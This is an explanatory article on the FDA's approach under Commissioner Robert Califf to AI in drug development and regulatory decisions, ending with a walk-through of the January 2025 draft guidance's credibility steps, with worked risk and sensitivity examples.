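# Robert Califf's FDA on AI in drug development and regulatory decisions

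## The FDA's centers and their March 2024 joint paper on AI

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States. The cardiologist Robert Califf led it from February 2022 to January 2025, as artificial intelligence (AI) became common in the evidence that drug companies send to the agency. Califf's FDA had to work out when to trust such evidence. It published a discussion paper in May 2023, and its medical product centers published a joint paper in March 2024. In January 2025, the agency proposed a method for judging the AI models behind drug evidence.

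### What the FDA decides, and how

The FDA decides whether the evidence shows a drug to be safe and effective for its intended use, and whether the manufacturer can make it to a reliable standard of quality. The sponsor, the company or person responsible for a drug's trials, application or marketing, normally runs the trials and sends the results to FDA reviewers. A sponsor who fails to persuade them cannot put the drug on the market. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, Meyers West and Kak (2024) attribute the drug industry's strong motive to obey the law to this requirement. They argue that large technology companies need no such approval and can simply budget for fines.

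Three FDA centers regulate medical products. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) handles drugs. The Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) handles vaccines, blood products, gene therapies and other biologics, though CDER reviews some biologics, including antibodies. The Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) handles devices, from pacemakers to software that analyzes X-rays. When a product combines these categories, such as a syringe prefilled with a drug, the Office of Combination Products (OCP) decides which center takes the lead.

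The FDA can set out what it expects of companies in regulations or in guidance. Regulations are legally binding, and the agency normally has to propose them and take public comment before they take effect. Guidance describes the agency's current thinking and is not binding. *The future of AI regulation in drug development* describes an FDA that relies heavily on guidance and case-by-case judgment and remains free to depart from its own documents. Critics say this approach gives companies less certainty and makes the agency less accountable.

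A draft guidance, which is a published proposal open to comment, carries even less weight. An FDA bulletin on one of the agency's 2025 AI drafts carried the note "not for implementation at this time". Companies still study drafts closely. Crowell & Moring's *After Trump Executive Orders, FDA Removes Diversity Guidance From Website* explains that, until a final version exists, a draft is often the clearest sign of what the FDA thinks. In January 2025, the agency had removed draft guidance on diversity in clinical trials, which left sponsors unsure how reviewers would treat the subject. Califf, who had left office shortly before the removal, told NPR (2025) that making such information hard to get was serious, "especially if you punish people for doing things by the old information".

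That was the end of Califf's second term. AuntMinnie (2021), a radiology news site, reported that President Obama chose Califf, a longtime Duke University professor, for his first term in September 2015. The Senate confirmed him in February 2016, and he served until the change of administration in January 2017. He then became a senior adviser at Verily Life Sciences and Google Health, before President Biden nominated him again in November 2021. Some senators objected to his ties to drug companies; Joe Manchin had voted against him in 2016 and said he would do so again. Califf's time at Duke is also relevant to the AI work because he led the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative there, a partnership that the FDA and the university founded to improve how researchers run trials, according to FDA's *REdI 2022 Bios* (2022).

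### How AI entered drug submissions

The FDA's working definition of AI is broad. It takes in any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people have set, and it includes machine learning, in which an algorithm improves at a task by training on data. (The FDA (2026) now writes "super intelligence" for the same technology, under an executive order that changed the term across the federal government.)

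At a conference in December 2025, Tala Fakhouri, a former CDER policy official who had moved to the research company Parexel, listed several uses of AI in drug development. *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity on its approach* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that sponsors use AI to select patients for trials, predict outcomes and model how a drug's dose relates to its effect. They also use it to build "digital twins", simulated patients who can stand in for part of a comparison group, and to watch for safety problems after a drug goes on sale. Most of the submissions involving AI concern cancer.

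The FDA's counts of drug submissions with AI components do not match. In early 2024 Califf put the number at 300 drug and biologic submissions since 1995, alongside more than 700 for AI-enabled devices, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI medical products paper advocates for a tailored risk-based regulatory framework*. CDER's page, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, gives over 500 for 2016 to 2023. CDER's count is about 200 higher, even though it covers eight years and Califf's covers almost thirty, and CDER does not explain the difference on the page. Fakhouri dates CDER's first such submission to 2016, which is hard to reconcile with Califf's count starting in 1995.

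The later trend is clearer. Fakhouri's total for CDER was more than 800 submissions since 2016, and *Methodological and regulatory considerations for causal AI in drug development* (Lee, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a paper with CDER authors, gives the same figure. If CDER counted the same way throughout, it received roughly 300 in the two years after 2023, compared with an average of about 60 a year before. These figures count submissions, and one drug can produce several over its life, so they don't show how many medicines were developed with help from AI.

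CDER and its sister centers sought outside views before proposing any method. In December 2022 the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy convened an expert workshop on the FDA's behalf. In May 2023 the agency published a discussion paper, *Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in the Development of Drug and Biological Products*, and requested feedback. A discussion paper ranks below a draft guidance because it contains questions but no recommendations. This one covered a drug's whole life, including manufacturing and the years after approval. According to Lee and colleagues, its topics included matching patients to trials, detecting unrecognized drug effects and analyzing real-world data, meaning records such as insurance claims and hospital charts that were not collected for a trial. The FDA also asked companies how they monitor a model once it is in use.

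More than 800 comments came from 65 organizations and other parties, according to Baser (2026) in *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*. That is about a dozen each, so the total probably reflects many separate points from a fairly small group of respondents.

### The joint paper

On March 15, 2024, CDER, CBER, CDRH and OCP published *Artificial Intelligence and Medical Products*, a joint paper on how they were coordinating their plans. The FDA said in its announcement that the paper would help align and streamline its work on AI. Califf wrote a short letter to go with it.

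Lawyers offered two explanations for the timing. King & Spalding, in *FDA Publishes White Paper on Artificial Intelligence & Medical Products* (2024), saw the paper as a first response to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which had told the health department to draw up a plan for the technology. Lawyers at Faegre Drinker, in *FDA Publishes New Artificial Intelligence & Medical Products White Paper* (2024), pointed out that the European Parliament had approved the EU's AI Act two days earlier, and suspected some rivalry between regulators. Both may be right, but the evidence for the executive order is firmer, because the centers took their definition of AI from it.

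The paper is based on the principle that oversight should depend on risk. The centers wanted one framework of standards and scientific tools that they could apply across AI uses and tailor to each product. They explained the need for tailoring in a footnote on the first page, writing that a device may itself run on AI, whereas a finished drug "will generally not include AI". Faegre Drinker called the distinction "at once, patently obvious and unexpectedly clarifying", and it underlies the FDA's later approach to AI in drug development. Because a drug generally contains no algorithm to test, reviewers have to judge the evidence that an algorithm helped to produce.

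The FDA revised both the joint paper and the 2023 discussion paper in February 2025. The law firms' accounts of the joint paper date from the weeks after its release and describe the original text.

### Four areas of focus

The centers grouped their plans under four headings, beginning with collaboration. They said they would seek views from developers, patient groups, academics and foreign regulators on issues that the law firm Covington lists as transparency, explainability, governance, bias, cybersecurity and quality assurance. They also promised educational programs for regulators, clinicians, patients, researchers and companies, and work with other countries toward common standards. King & Spalding, another law firm, noted that the centers had not specified how they would gather outside views, and guessed that they would use the usual public workshops and comment periods.

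The FDA followed the paper with a workshop on August 6, 2024, held with the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, the partnership Califf had once led. The keynote address covered the same four areas, according to *Harnessing the AI/ML in Drug and Biological Products Discovery and Development*. The FDA held another workshop in October 2025. CDER and CBER also developed ten guiding principles for AI in drug development with the European Medicines Agency, and the FDA lists them under January 2026.

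The centers were most specific about their next topic, regulatory approaches. They planned to track trends in AI so they could spot gaps in their own knowledge and adapt their reviews in time. They would also support research into ways of evaluating algorithms, including methods for finding bias and for checking that a model still works when clinical conditions change. For example, a hospital may change its equipment or its mix of patients, and a model trained on the old data can then make errors even though nobody has changed the model. The centers also planned to build on existing work, such as the 2023 discussion paper and a CDER program on advanced manufacturing, and they committed to three guidance documents.

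The centers' starting point for standards and best practices was ten principles of good machine learning practice that the FDA had issued in October 2021 with its Canadian and British counterparts. The three regulators wrote them for devices, but Lee and colleagues consider them applicable to drugs too. The centers planned to add best practices for monitoring AI-enabled products over the long term and a framework for assuring the quality of AI tools. They would also look for good ways to document that the data behind a model are fit for use, including that they adequately represent the patients the product is meant for.

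On research, the centers said they would support three kinds of demonstration projects. The first would show where bias can enter during AI development and how to address it. The second would examine health inequities associated with the use of AI in product development. The third would monitor AI tools over time to check whether they still meet standards and remain reliable.

### The three guidance documents

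Only one of the three promised documents concerned drugs. It was to be a draft guidance on using AI to support regulatory decisions about drugs and biological products. The other two concerned devices. One was a final guidance on "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make to its software. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The other was a draft guidance on managing AI-enabled device software over its life cycle and on what to include in an application to market it. King & Spalding found all three on the centers' published agendas for 2024.

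All three documents appeared more or less on time. The FDA issued the final guidance on change plans in December 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Guidance Eases Burden for AI-Enabled Medical Device Changes* (2025). It released both drafts on January 6, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drug, Medical Device Makers Get FDA Draft Guidance on AI Usage* (2025). In the drug draft, the agency set out seven steps for deciding whether an AI model is credible enough for a particular use.

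The FDA kept its promise to publish a draft, but that is a limited achievement. Baser still listed the drug guidance as a draft in September 2026, twenty months after its release, along with the device life cycle guidance. Of the three documents, the FDA has finished only the one on changes to device software.

### How lawyers and industry received the paper

The law firm Faegre Drinker found no new statement of the FDA's position in the paper, only references to existing guidance and a restatement of existing policy. King & Spalding, another law firm, found no specific detail on how the agency would act in any of the four areas. The paper's wording supports these criticisms. Falconer (2024), in *FDA Publishes Paper Detailing Actions It Intends to Take Regarding the Uses*, listed the commitments one by one, and most of them use verbs like "promote", "explore", "support" and "consider", which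 make it hard to show that a commitment has been broken. The three guidance documents were the exception, since anyone could check whether they were published.

Two firms saw more significance in who had signed the paper. Faegre Drinker read OCP's presence as a possible admission that the FDA's main practical problem with AI is deciding which center has jurisdiction. McDermott Will & Emery gave much the same reading in *FDA Charts Course for Regulating AI Used in Medical Products*. For example, if a company uses an AI program to pick out the patients who should receive its drug, CDER will judge the drug, but the program may count as a device and so fall to CDRH. The joint paper contains no rule for such cases. CDER did reorganize its own AI work that year, replacing a steering committee, a policy working group and a staff network with an AI Council that had the power to make decisions.

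Industry responded more warmly than the lawyers did. The Alliance for AI in Healthcare, a trade group whose contributors included people from drug and health technology companies, called the paper "a strong step toward advancing responsible AI innovation" in *FDA's Collaborative Approach to Promoting Responsible AI in Medical Products*. This welcome is not surprising, since the alliance's members want predictable rules and the centers had just promised them some. The alliance was praising the paper's direction, so its view doesn't contradict that of the lawyers, who were looking for content.

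Besides offering praise, the alliance asked the FDA to hear from newer companies with little regulatory experience and to draw on existing work on bias and quality before developing its own. It also wanted more data on patients' social circumstances and caregivers' experiences. To show why, it cited a risk-prediction program, applied to millions of people, that had failed to flag Black patients with more chronic illnesses as needing extra care. The program relied on figures for past health spending, which unequal access to care had distorted.

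## Califf's public case for AI and Califf's warnings

Califf was blunter in speeches and interviews than the centers were in their joint paper. He expected AI to help at nearly every stage of drug development. He also believed American hospitals had no way to check whether the AI they bought was working. Most of his warnings were about hospital software, and only some apply to the evidence behind a drug.

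### What Califf expected AI to do for drugs

Califf presented much of his positive case for AI to fellow regulators in February 2024, in *Remarks by Commissioner Robert Califf to the AIRIS Workshop*. He began by saying that electronic hospital records, insurance claims and wearable sensors let researchers gather more complex data with far less effort and cost, and that AI can help them find patterns in it. He said the FDA already better understood why patients with the same disease differ in how it progresses and how they respond to treatment.

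Califf listed uses of AI that the FDA had seen in submissions. Fakhouri would later describe some of them, such as choosing doses and watching for safety problems after approval. Sponsors were also using AI to discover drugs, find new uses for old ones, improve trial design, and assess endpoints (the outcomes used to judge a drug in a trial) and biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease or of a drug's effect). Califf added that the FDA was working to refine, reduce or replace some animal studies, including toxicity studies. Five months earlier, in *Remarks by Commissioner Robert M. Califf to the 2023 Global Summit*, he had predicted substantial changes in how manufacturers measure and control drug production.

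His most concrete example, in *Remarks by Commissioner Califf to the 2024 FDA Regulatory Education for Industry* (May 2024), was that CDER and CBER had accepted AI readings of liver biopsies into their biomarker qualification program. The readings are for MASH (formerly NASH), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and eventually scarring. To see whether a drug helps, researchers take a small piece of liver before and after treatment, and a pathologist scores each slide. Pathologists can score the same slide differently, which makes a real effect harder to detect. A fixed algorithm always gives the same image the same score, but that score can be wrong, so the FDA needs evidence that the scores are accurate as well as consistent.

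Once the FDA qualifies a biomarker, any sponsor can rely on it for the stated purpose without justifying it again. Acceptance into the program comes well before that and means only that the agency has agreed to review the evidence. The program had also accepted an AI-based biomarker that combines several measures to estimate a patient's risk of cardiovascular problems.

Califf wanted the FDA's own staff to use AI too. In a column for the agency's website, *Harnessing the Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that automating repetitive administrative work would give staff more time to weigh evidence and explain their decisions to the public. In 2023 he had compared this to relieving doctors of paperwork, and expected language models to aid staff rather than replace them. The FDA's toxicology research center was already supporting CDER with models for drug safety review.

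In these speeches, Califf described many uses of AI but reported very few results. He gave no figures for trials shortened, failures avoided or staff hours saved. In 2023 he had said that new information technology succeeds when an institution does its basic job with better outcomes at lower cost, but he did not show that AI in drug development had passed this test.

### Drift, follow-up and money

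On March 5, 2024, ten days before the joint paper came out, Califf addressed the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit whose members include hospitals, technology companies and patient advocates. In *Remarks by FDA Commissioner Robert M. Califf to the Coalition for Health*, he asked how anyone would know whether an AI application was effective.

The FDA considers a medical product effective if it helps people live longer, feel better or function better. It can also accept a change in a biomarker that is at least reasonably likely to predict such a benefit. It does not consider cost when judging effectiveness. Califf wanted hospitals to hold AI to a similar standard, but he argued that they were unable to do so.

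Califf's argument starts with the claim that an algorithm's accuracy "will drift if left untended", often unpredictably and sometimes dangerously. He often described this as the algorithm itself changing. In an NPR interview, KBIA's *AI has been used in healthcare for decades now* (2024), he said that AI algorithms "are changing every day". That is misleading for many of the devices the FDA had cleared, because companies have to lock an algorithm in its final cleared form, according to HealthExec's *FDA commissioner urges health systems to strengthen AI quality oversight*. A locked algorithm can still lose accuracy when a hospital's equipment or patients change. The radiologist Nina Kottler told HealthExec that some technical changes may matter more than differences in patients' race and ethnicity.

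To detect drift, a hospital has to know what happened to its patients. If a program predicts who will have a stroke within a year, the hospital can check those predictions only if it learns who had one, including patients who moved away or went to a different emergency room. Califf therefore asked for complete follow-up of the people an algorithm is applied to, or at least of a valid sample of them.

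American health systems mostly can't provide this. Califf said they could monitor a model systematically only during a patient's hospital stay, because the country has no connected way of following patients afterward. He later blamed this on "culture and data hoarding". He told HealthExec that when he wanted to know how well COVID-19 vaccines were working, it was easier to call Israel, which centralizes its health data, than to look at data from the American states. When a conventional medical product requires a study after approval, the manufacturer pays for the follow-up. Califf thought it was unclear who would pay for it with hospital AI.

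Califf said he was hearing that hospitals judged AI by whether it would improve "the bottom line" of the part of the organization buying it. He feared that AI would be used mainly to raise margins, even where that conflicted with patients' health. By October 2024 he had gone further, saying in MedCity News' *4 Things That Worry FDA Commissioner Robert Califf* that hospitals were using AI mostly to separate profitable patients from unprofitable ones.

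The claim about money is the weakest part of Califf's argument. He was reporting what he had heard, and hospitals have financial motives whether or not they can follow their patients, so better data would not necessarily change what they buy. There is some evidence for the trend. *Fresh data on hospital AI use & Califf dishes on tech* (Aguilar, 2025) describes a federal analysis that found 71% of surveyed hospitals used predictive AI in their records software in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier, with striking growth in uses such as billing. These figures don't show that sorting patients by profit is the main use.

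Califf also said repeatedly that he knew of no American health system able to validate an algorithm in the setting where it was used. Stanford Medicine (2025) reported the same warning from him in a JAMA report a year later. The claim may be slightly too strong. In Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, described one of the country's best-resourced hospitals as spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. So a rich hospital can apparently oversee a few models but can't afford to oversee hundreds.

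### Which warnings apply to drugs

Califf told NPR that a drug is "the same thing for the rest of its existence". However, a model used to produce evidence about the drug might drift.

In many cases, a model isn't used long enough for its performance to drift as its inputs change. A sponsor might use a model only once, to pick the dose for its next trial. The danger there is that the model was wrong for those patients from the start. Drift matters for models that stay in use, such as one that controls a production line or screens reports of side effects for years. It could also affect a model that analyzes biopsies throughout a long trial, if laboratories change how they prepare or scan the slides. The January 2025 draft guidance includes recommendations for maintaining such models.

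The follow-up problem is much smaller inside a trial, because the sponsor pays to track the participants. After leaving office, Califf told Politico (2025) that health systems must follow patients over time "just like you're doing a study pre-market". The problem returns once a drug is on sale, or when a sponsor uses hospital records as evidence. Califf's call to Israel was about vaccines. They are among the products the FDA regulates most closely, yet he could not easily get the American data.

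The Duke Clinical Research Institute, which Califf helped found, held a meeting on late-stage trials in January 2026 that supports this part of his case. The institute's *AI in Clinical Development* (2026) concludes that poor or inaccessible data will hold AI back however sophisticated the model. Participants suggested using supervisory AI agents to watch other models for drift and alert someone when a threshold is crossed, but warned that these agents could make the system more complex and fragile. They did not see data or technology as the biggest obstacle, however, and ranked slow governance, poor incentives and fear of regulatory inspections ahead of AI's performance.

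Califf's point about hospitals buying AI for financial reasons does not apply directly to drug development. A sponsor can't win approval by showing that AI saved it money, since the FDA requires evidence about patients. But sponsors still consider profit when choosing which diseases and patients to study. Aguilar reports that in September 2025 Califf included "companies that are making medical products" among those applying technology mainly to their own finances.

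### The JAMA article

Califf and two FDA colleagues, Haider Warraich and Troy Tazbaz, brought these ideas together in *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), which JAMA published online in October 2024. They wanted regulators to coordinate across industries and countries, adopt flexible methods that could keep pace with AI, and set rules workable for small companies as well as large ones. Above all, they wanted developers and hospitals to keep testing AI where it is used and to judge it by patients' health rather than financial return.

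The three officials wrote in the article that the FDA "sees great potential in the application of AI in drug development and clinical research", a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA officials outline need for oversight of AI in healthcare, biomedicine*. They expected AI to combine trial results, safety surveillance and patient feedback, which analysts had previously kept separate, and so reveal side effects or unexpected benefits sooner. They attached two conditions, that sponsors be open about how they used AI before approval and that regulators have the skill to evaluate it. The FDA published its draft guidance on drugs less than three months later.

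Many models are safe and effective only if someone keeps checking how they perform, and the officials warned that the effort required "could be beyond any current regulatory scheme". They compared the monitoring a hospital might need to the monitoring of a patient in intensive care. According to MedTech Dive, they thought that neither developers nor clinicians were fully equipped for the task, and that the FDA might need new legal powers to use some of the more adaptive approaches it had tried.

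Language models made the problem worse. The FDA had not yet authorized one, and the officials pointed out that even a model used only to summarize a doctor's notes can add diagnoses nobody discussed. They did not want to rely on clinicians to catch every error, and called for better tools to assess these models in the settings where they would be used.

Scale is a far smaller problem for AI used in drug evidence. A hospital tool may run at hundreds of sites with different equipment and patients, and each site may need repeated checks. A model used to support a drug application usually has one sponsor and a defined purpose. FDA reviewers can question that sponsor before deciding, though the agency still needs enough people who understand the answers.

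### Who would do the checking

Califf did not think the FDA could oversee AI alone. In January 2024 he called the agency a "convener" for AI and expected it to need outside help, according to Citeline's *US FDA’s Role In Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Development Is ‘Convener,’ Califf Says*. That October he preferred to call it a "referee". He told the HLTH conference that industry was the first line of defense, and that the FDA would have to be two or three times its size to watch everything. Outsiders might help write the rules, but he wanted the agency to have the final say.

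Califf liked to compare this with food safety, where farmers follow the FDA's rules between inspections that may be five years apart. The comparison is flawed because a farmer can follow a protocol for clean water, whereas hospitals, by Califf's own account, lacked the data to do what he was asking.

One proposed answer was a national network of assurance laboratories, outside bodies that would test AI models against agreed standards. Leaders of the Coalition for Health AI made the proposal in JAMA in late 2023, and Anderson later spoke of roughly 30 labs. The labs were meant for AI used in hospitals and clinics and would not have replaced the FDA's review of drug evidence. Califf gave the idea measured support in his March 2024 speech, saying the agency was considering such a network and an audit framework.

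Critics objected mainly to who would run the labs. At a hearing in May 2024, Gizmodo reports, the Republican representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks said the arrangement showed signs of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. Republicans later complained of "fee-based assurance labs" made up of competing companies, according to Healthcare IT News' *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*. Large technology firms belonged to the coalition, and smaller firms feared having to pass a rival's test. The coalition replied that it had hundreds of startup members and "no interest in pushing a certain regulation", Fierce Healthcare reported. Tazbaz, a nonvoting member of its board, stepped down in July 2024 along with another federal health official.

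In October 2024, about 80 people from the coalition's member organizations met to discuss the labs and were still asking who the customers would be and who would pay. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two labs would be running by the end of the year.

By Califf's own reasoning, a laboratory that tests a model before a hospital buys it can't tell whether the model will still work two years later. Califf had spoken of labs that would help manage AI throughout its life, but the coalition first focused on testing before purchase. Anderson later told Fierce Healthcare that this had been the wrong guess, and that doctors and nurses were more interested in monitoring tools already in use.

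The coalition gave up on the labs around the start of 2025 but did not announce the change until June. It turned to partnerships with companies that help hospitals manage their AI. In October, Califf's successor Marty Makary and the deputy health secretary Jim O'Neill attacked the coalition in the Washington Examiner article *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* and refused to fund assurance labs with taxpayer money. The coalition had already abandoned the labs, so this refusal mainly ruled out reviving the idea with federal money.

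### Since leaving office

Califf's position on hospital AI stayed much the same after he returned to Duke in 2025. He thought the FDA should oversee the standards and health systems should mostly be the ones to apply them. About 100 days after leaving the FDA, he asked an audience of regulatory specialists who would set the standards for weighing an AI's benefits against its risks, and said the agency needed to be involved. North Carolina Biotechnology Center's *Former FDA Commissioner Califf* also reports the hope that better data and AI could give drug companies higher success rates and patients more affordable prices. Higher success rates would not guarantee lower prices, since a company that fails less often can keep the savings.

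He was more critical that September. In response to a question, he agreed that AI in health care was overhyped and complained that he heard "way too much about the money". He expected more deregulation and little change for several years in what he called the "Wild West" of health AI.

Califf remained hopeful about AI in clinical trials but was scathing about how people ran them. In *Two Former FDA Chiefs, Two Very Different Warnings* (Schell, 2025), he says that trials are "actually taking longer" even though researchers know better than ever how to design them. He argued that sponsors collect too much data. In research on drugs for infections, FDA reviewers never used 94% of the data that trial sites had gathered. Califf wanted to use AI and electronic records to cheaply capture the data that ordinary care already produces, and to answer questions about patients' outcomes faster. He did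 not want companies to use AI to pick out profitable patients and drop the rest. Because cheaper collection could also make it easier to pile up data that nobody reads, he wanted sponsors to decide first what they needed to know.

Califf has also become more specific about which tasks AI can do without human oversight. As commissioner, he told NPR that, for the most part, AI should inform important decisions about a patient's care and a human should make them. *Why Dr. Robert Califf Isn't Pulling His Punches Anymore* (Schell, 2026) describes an interview in which he argued that some tasks in a trial need no human in the loop, that others absolutely do, and that regulators should use science rather than guesswork to tell them apart. *Informed Consent Isn't Broken — But It's Barely Working* (Schell, 2026) summarizes a recent essay of his on informed consent, the process by which patients agree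 to join a trial. The essay argues for digital tools and AI that could explain a study over time, in a form suited to each patient, instead of in one hurried conversation.

At a conference in Charlotte, covered in RAPS's *Convergence*, Califf said that regulations "need an update" and foresaw a place for AI assistants in regulatory work. He also recalled that as a medical student in the mid-1970s, he helped his mentor with one of the first patient databases, which recorded cardiovascular procedures as part of ordinary care and followed the patients for life.

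## The January 2025 draft guidance and its seven steps

Califf had asked hospitals to show that their AI worked for their own patients. In his last weeks in office, the FDA issued draft guidance proposing a way for drug companies to show that the AI they used to produce evidence could be trusted. In its press release, the agency called the draft its first guidance on AI in the development of drugs and biologics, and said its staff were already reviewing applications in line with the proposal.

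The agency drew on research, comments on its 2023 discussion paper and another discussion paper about manufacturing, and its own reviews of submissions with AI components. It again gave different counts of those submissions, with more than 500 in the press release and over 300 in the Federal Register notice published a day later.

### What the draft covers

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies to AI models whose output supports a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The drugs include biologics and animal medicines. The decisions include the FDA's own rulings and steps that companies take to comply with its rules, such as checking a batch before releasing it. The agency lists uses such as replacing some animal studies, predicting how the body will handle a dose, measuring trial outcomes from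 wearable sensors, and processing reports of side effects.

The FDA excludes drug discovery from the draft guidance, so a company can use AI to find a promising molecule without going through the seven steps. It must still test that molecule in the laboratory and in people. The FDA also excludes AI that only makes a company's internal work more efficient, for example by allocating staff or drafting a submission. Baser points out that these two exclusions cover most of the AI projects that drug companies announce publicly.

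The exclusion for internal work applies only if the AI does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. The draft would therefore cover a program that decides which hospital records count as heart attacks in a trial, but not one that polishes the wording of a submission. The FDA invites sponsors to ask if they are unsure whether the draft covers their use of AI. The draft does not explain when an AI model counts as a medical device, the question of jurisdiction that lawyers had raised about the joint paper.

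The FDA gives four reasons why AI needs special care. Training data vary in quality, size and how well they represent patients, which can bias the results. People may struggle to understand how a model reached its conclusion, so the agency wants sponsors to describe their methods in detail. The uncertainty of a model's output can also be hard to measure. Finally, a model's performance can change through data drift, which Califf had stressed as a problem in hospitals.

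### Steps 1 to 3: the question, the model's role and the risk

The FDA adapted the first three steps from V&V40, a standard the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018 for computer models of medical devices. Engineers use such models to simulate, for example, the stresses on a metal implant. In the FDA's 2024 webinar on a related device guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, agency scientist Pras Pathmanathan advised against questions as broad as whether a device is safe. A better question is whether the implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst load engineers expect.

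V&V40 was written for models based on physics, and the device guidance excludes pure machine learning. A physics-based model starts from independently established equations, and engineers can check whether the software solves them correctly. But a machine learning model derives its rules from data, so a reviewer needs to know much more about the data. The FDA borrowed only the standard's general concepts and wrote its own list of questions about AI models.

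In step 1, the sponsor defines the question of interest, the specific question, decision or concern that the model helps to address. The FDA illustrates this with two invented products. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in a clinic for 24 hours after a dose. The data showed that some participants were at low risk, and the sponsor now wants to send such participants home after dosing. Its question is which participants are at low risk.

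Drug B is an injectable medicine that comes in multidose vials. The manufacturer wants to use an AI system to check the fill level in images of every vial. The question is whether the vials meet the volume specifications.

Step 2 is to define the context of use, which is the model's role and scope in answering the question. The sponsor describes what it will model, how it will use the output and whether it will also use other evidence. For Drug A, the model predicts each person's risk from laboratory values and other characteristics recorded at the start, and its output alone determines who goes home. For Drug B, the model checks for deviations in volume, but the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before release.

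In step 3, the sponsor rates the model risk, which is the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. The rating combines model influence, which is how much the output contributes relative to the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how serious the outcome of a wrong answer would be. The FDA wants sponsors to consider how severe and how likely the harm would be. It plots the two ratings on a grid, and model risk rises with either one.

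Model risk therefore depends on how a company uses a model as well as on what could go wrong. A paper on plates for repairing broken ribs, *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, applies V&V40 to a simulation in two contexts of use. In one, the simulation is the only evidence for a design change. In the other, engineers also test plates physically, and the decision rests mainly on those tests.

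In the Drug A example, model influence is high because the model alone determines where a participant spends the night. Decision consequence is also high because a participant wrongly sent home could have a life-threatening reaction without proper treatment nearby. The FDA therefore rates the model risk as high.

For Drug B, the decision consequence is also high, since a vial with the wrong volume can lead to medication errors. A nurse might be unable to draw the full dose, or might combine vials to make one. But the FDA rates the model's influence as low because of the sample testing, which brings the model risk down to medium.

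The low rating for Drug B's model is debatable. Sample testing works well for finding faults that affect a whole batch, but the AI is the only check on most vials. Suppose 50 vials in a batch of 10,000 are underfilled and the manufacturer measures 20. The sample has about a 10% chance of including any of the underfilled vials. Whether sample testing justifies a low rating therefore depends on the size of the sample and the kind of error the manufacturer is worried about.

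### Step 4: planning the evidence

Once the sponsor has rated the risk, it writes a credibility assessment plan. Credibility means trust, based on evidence, in the model's performance for one context of use. The FDA wants the amount of evidence to match the risk. It may ask for very little information about some low-risk models, but for everything on its list and more about a high-risk model.

The sponsor begins the plan by describing the model's inputs, outputs and structure. The sponsor also explains how it chose the features (the measurable properties that the model uses) and why it took this approach. For Drug A, the features would include participants' demographic characteristics and laboratory values.

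The sponsor then describes the data used to develop the model. The model learns from training data, and developers use tuning data to compare versions and adjust settings. Both must be fit for use, which the FDA defines as relevant and reliable. Relevant data contain the key information and enough representative participants, and reliable data are accurate, complete and traceable. The sponsor also explains who or what supplied the labels. For Drug A, this means explaining how researchers decided which earlier participants had actually had the reaction, because a model trained on wrong labels will repeat the mistakes.

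The FDA asks sponsors to describe how they trained the model, including the learning method, the settings, the performance measures and the steps taken against overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. A sponsor that started from a pre-trained model should also specify the data used to train it. This could be difficult for a company building on a large commercial model, whose developer may not disclose its training data.

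Finally, the sponsor tests the finished model on data not used to develop it, which could come from a different trial or health system. If the development and test data overlap, the sponsor has to justify the overlap. The sponsor also has to explain why the test data suit the context of use, since a model can do well on old records and badly on the people in a new trial. Where a person works with the model, the FDA wants a test of how they perform together.

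The FDA lists many possible performance measures and asks for a confidence interval on each. The Drug A example shows why the choice of measure and the interval both matter. The FDA gives no figures for Drug A, so the numbers here are illustrative.

Suppose a trial has 1,000 participants, of whom 50 would have the reaction. A model that sent everyone home would be right about 950 of them, or 95%, but would miss all 50 reactions. Sensitivity, the share of the 50 whom the model correctly identifies as high risk, is more informative. At 90% sensitivity, the model identifies 45 and sends 5 home, while at 98% it identifies 49 and sends 1 home. The sponsor also needs to know how many of the other 950 the model keeps in the clinic unnecessarily, because a model that kept everyone there would have perfect sensitivity but spare no one the overnight stay.

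Suppose the sponsor reports 98% sensitivity because the model caught 49 of the 50 cases in its test data. The exact 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 89% to 99.9%. At the lower end, about 5 people would go home and have a life-threatening reaction, so the test cannot rule out the worse model.

More cases would narrow the interval. If the model caught 196 of 200, its sensitivity would still be 98%, but the interval would run from about 95% to 99.5%. But if one participant in 20 has the reaction, the sponsor needs records from about 4,000 people to find 200 cases, and it may not have treated that many while the drug is still in development.

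The FDA does not set a minimum sensitivity or a maximum width for the interval. Its two examples stop at step 3 because the agency considers the right evidence too dependent on the details of each program. Pathmanathan explained in the FDA webinar that engineers using the V&V40 standard list levels of rigor for each part of a test, such as one sample, several samples or a statistically meaningful number, and choose a level that fits the risk. The draft on drugs has no comparable scale, so a sponsor can establish that its model is high-risk and still not know how much testing will be enough.

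### Steps 5 to 7: testing the model and judging the result

Step 5 is to carry out the plan, preferably after discussing it with the FDA. In step 6, the sponsor writes up the results in a credibility assessment report and discloses any departures from the plan. Without that disclosure, a company could drop an unfavorable test or switch to a more flattering measure. The FDA wants to agree in advance on whether the sponsor will submit the report or keep it ready for an inspection.

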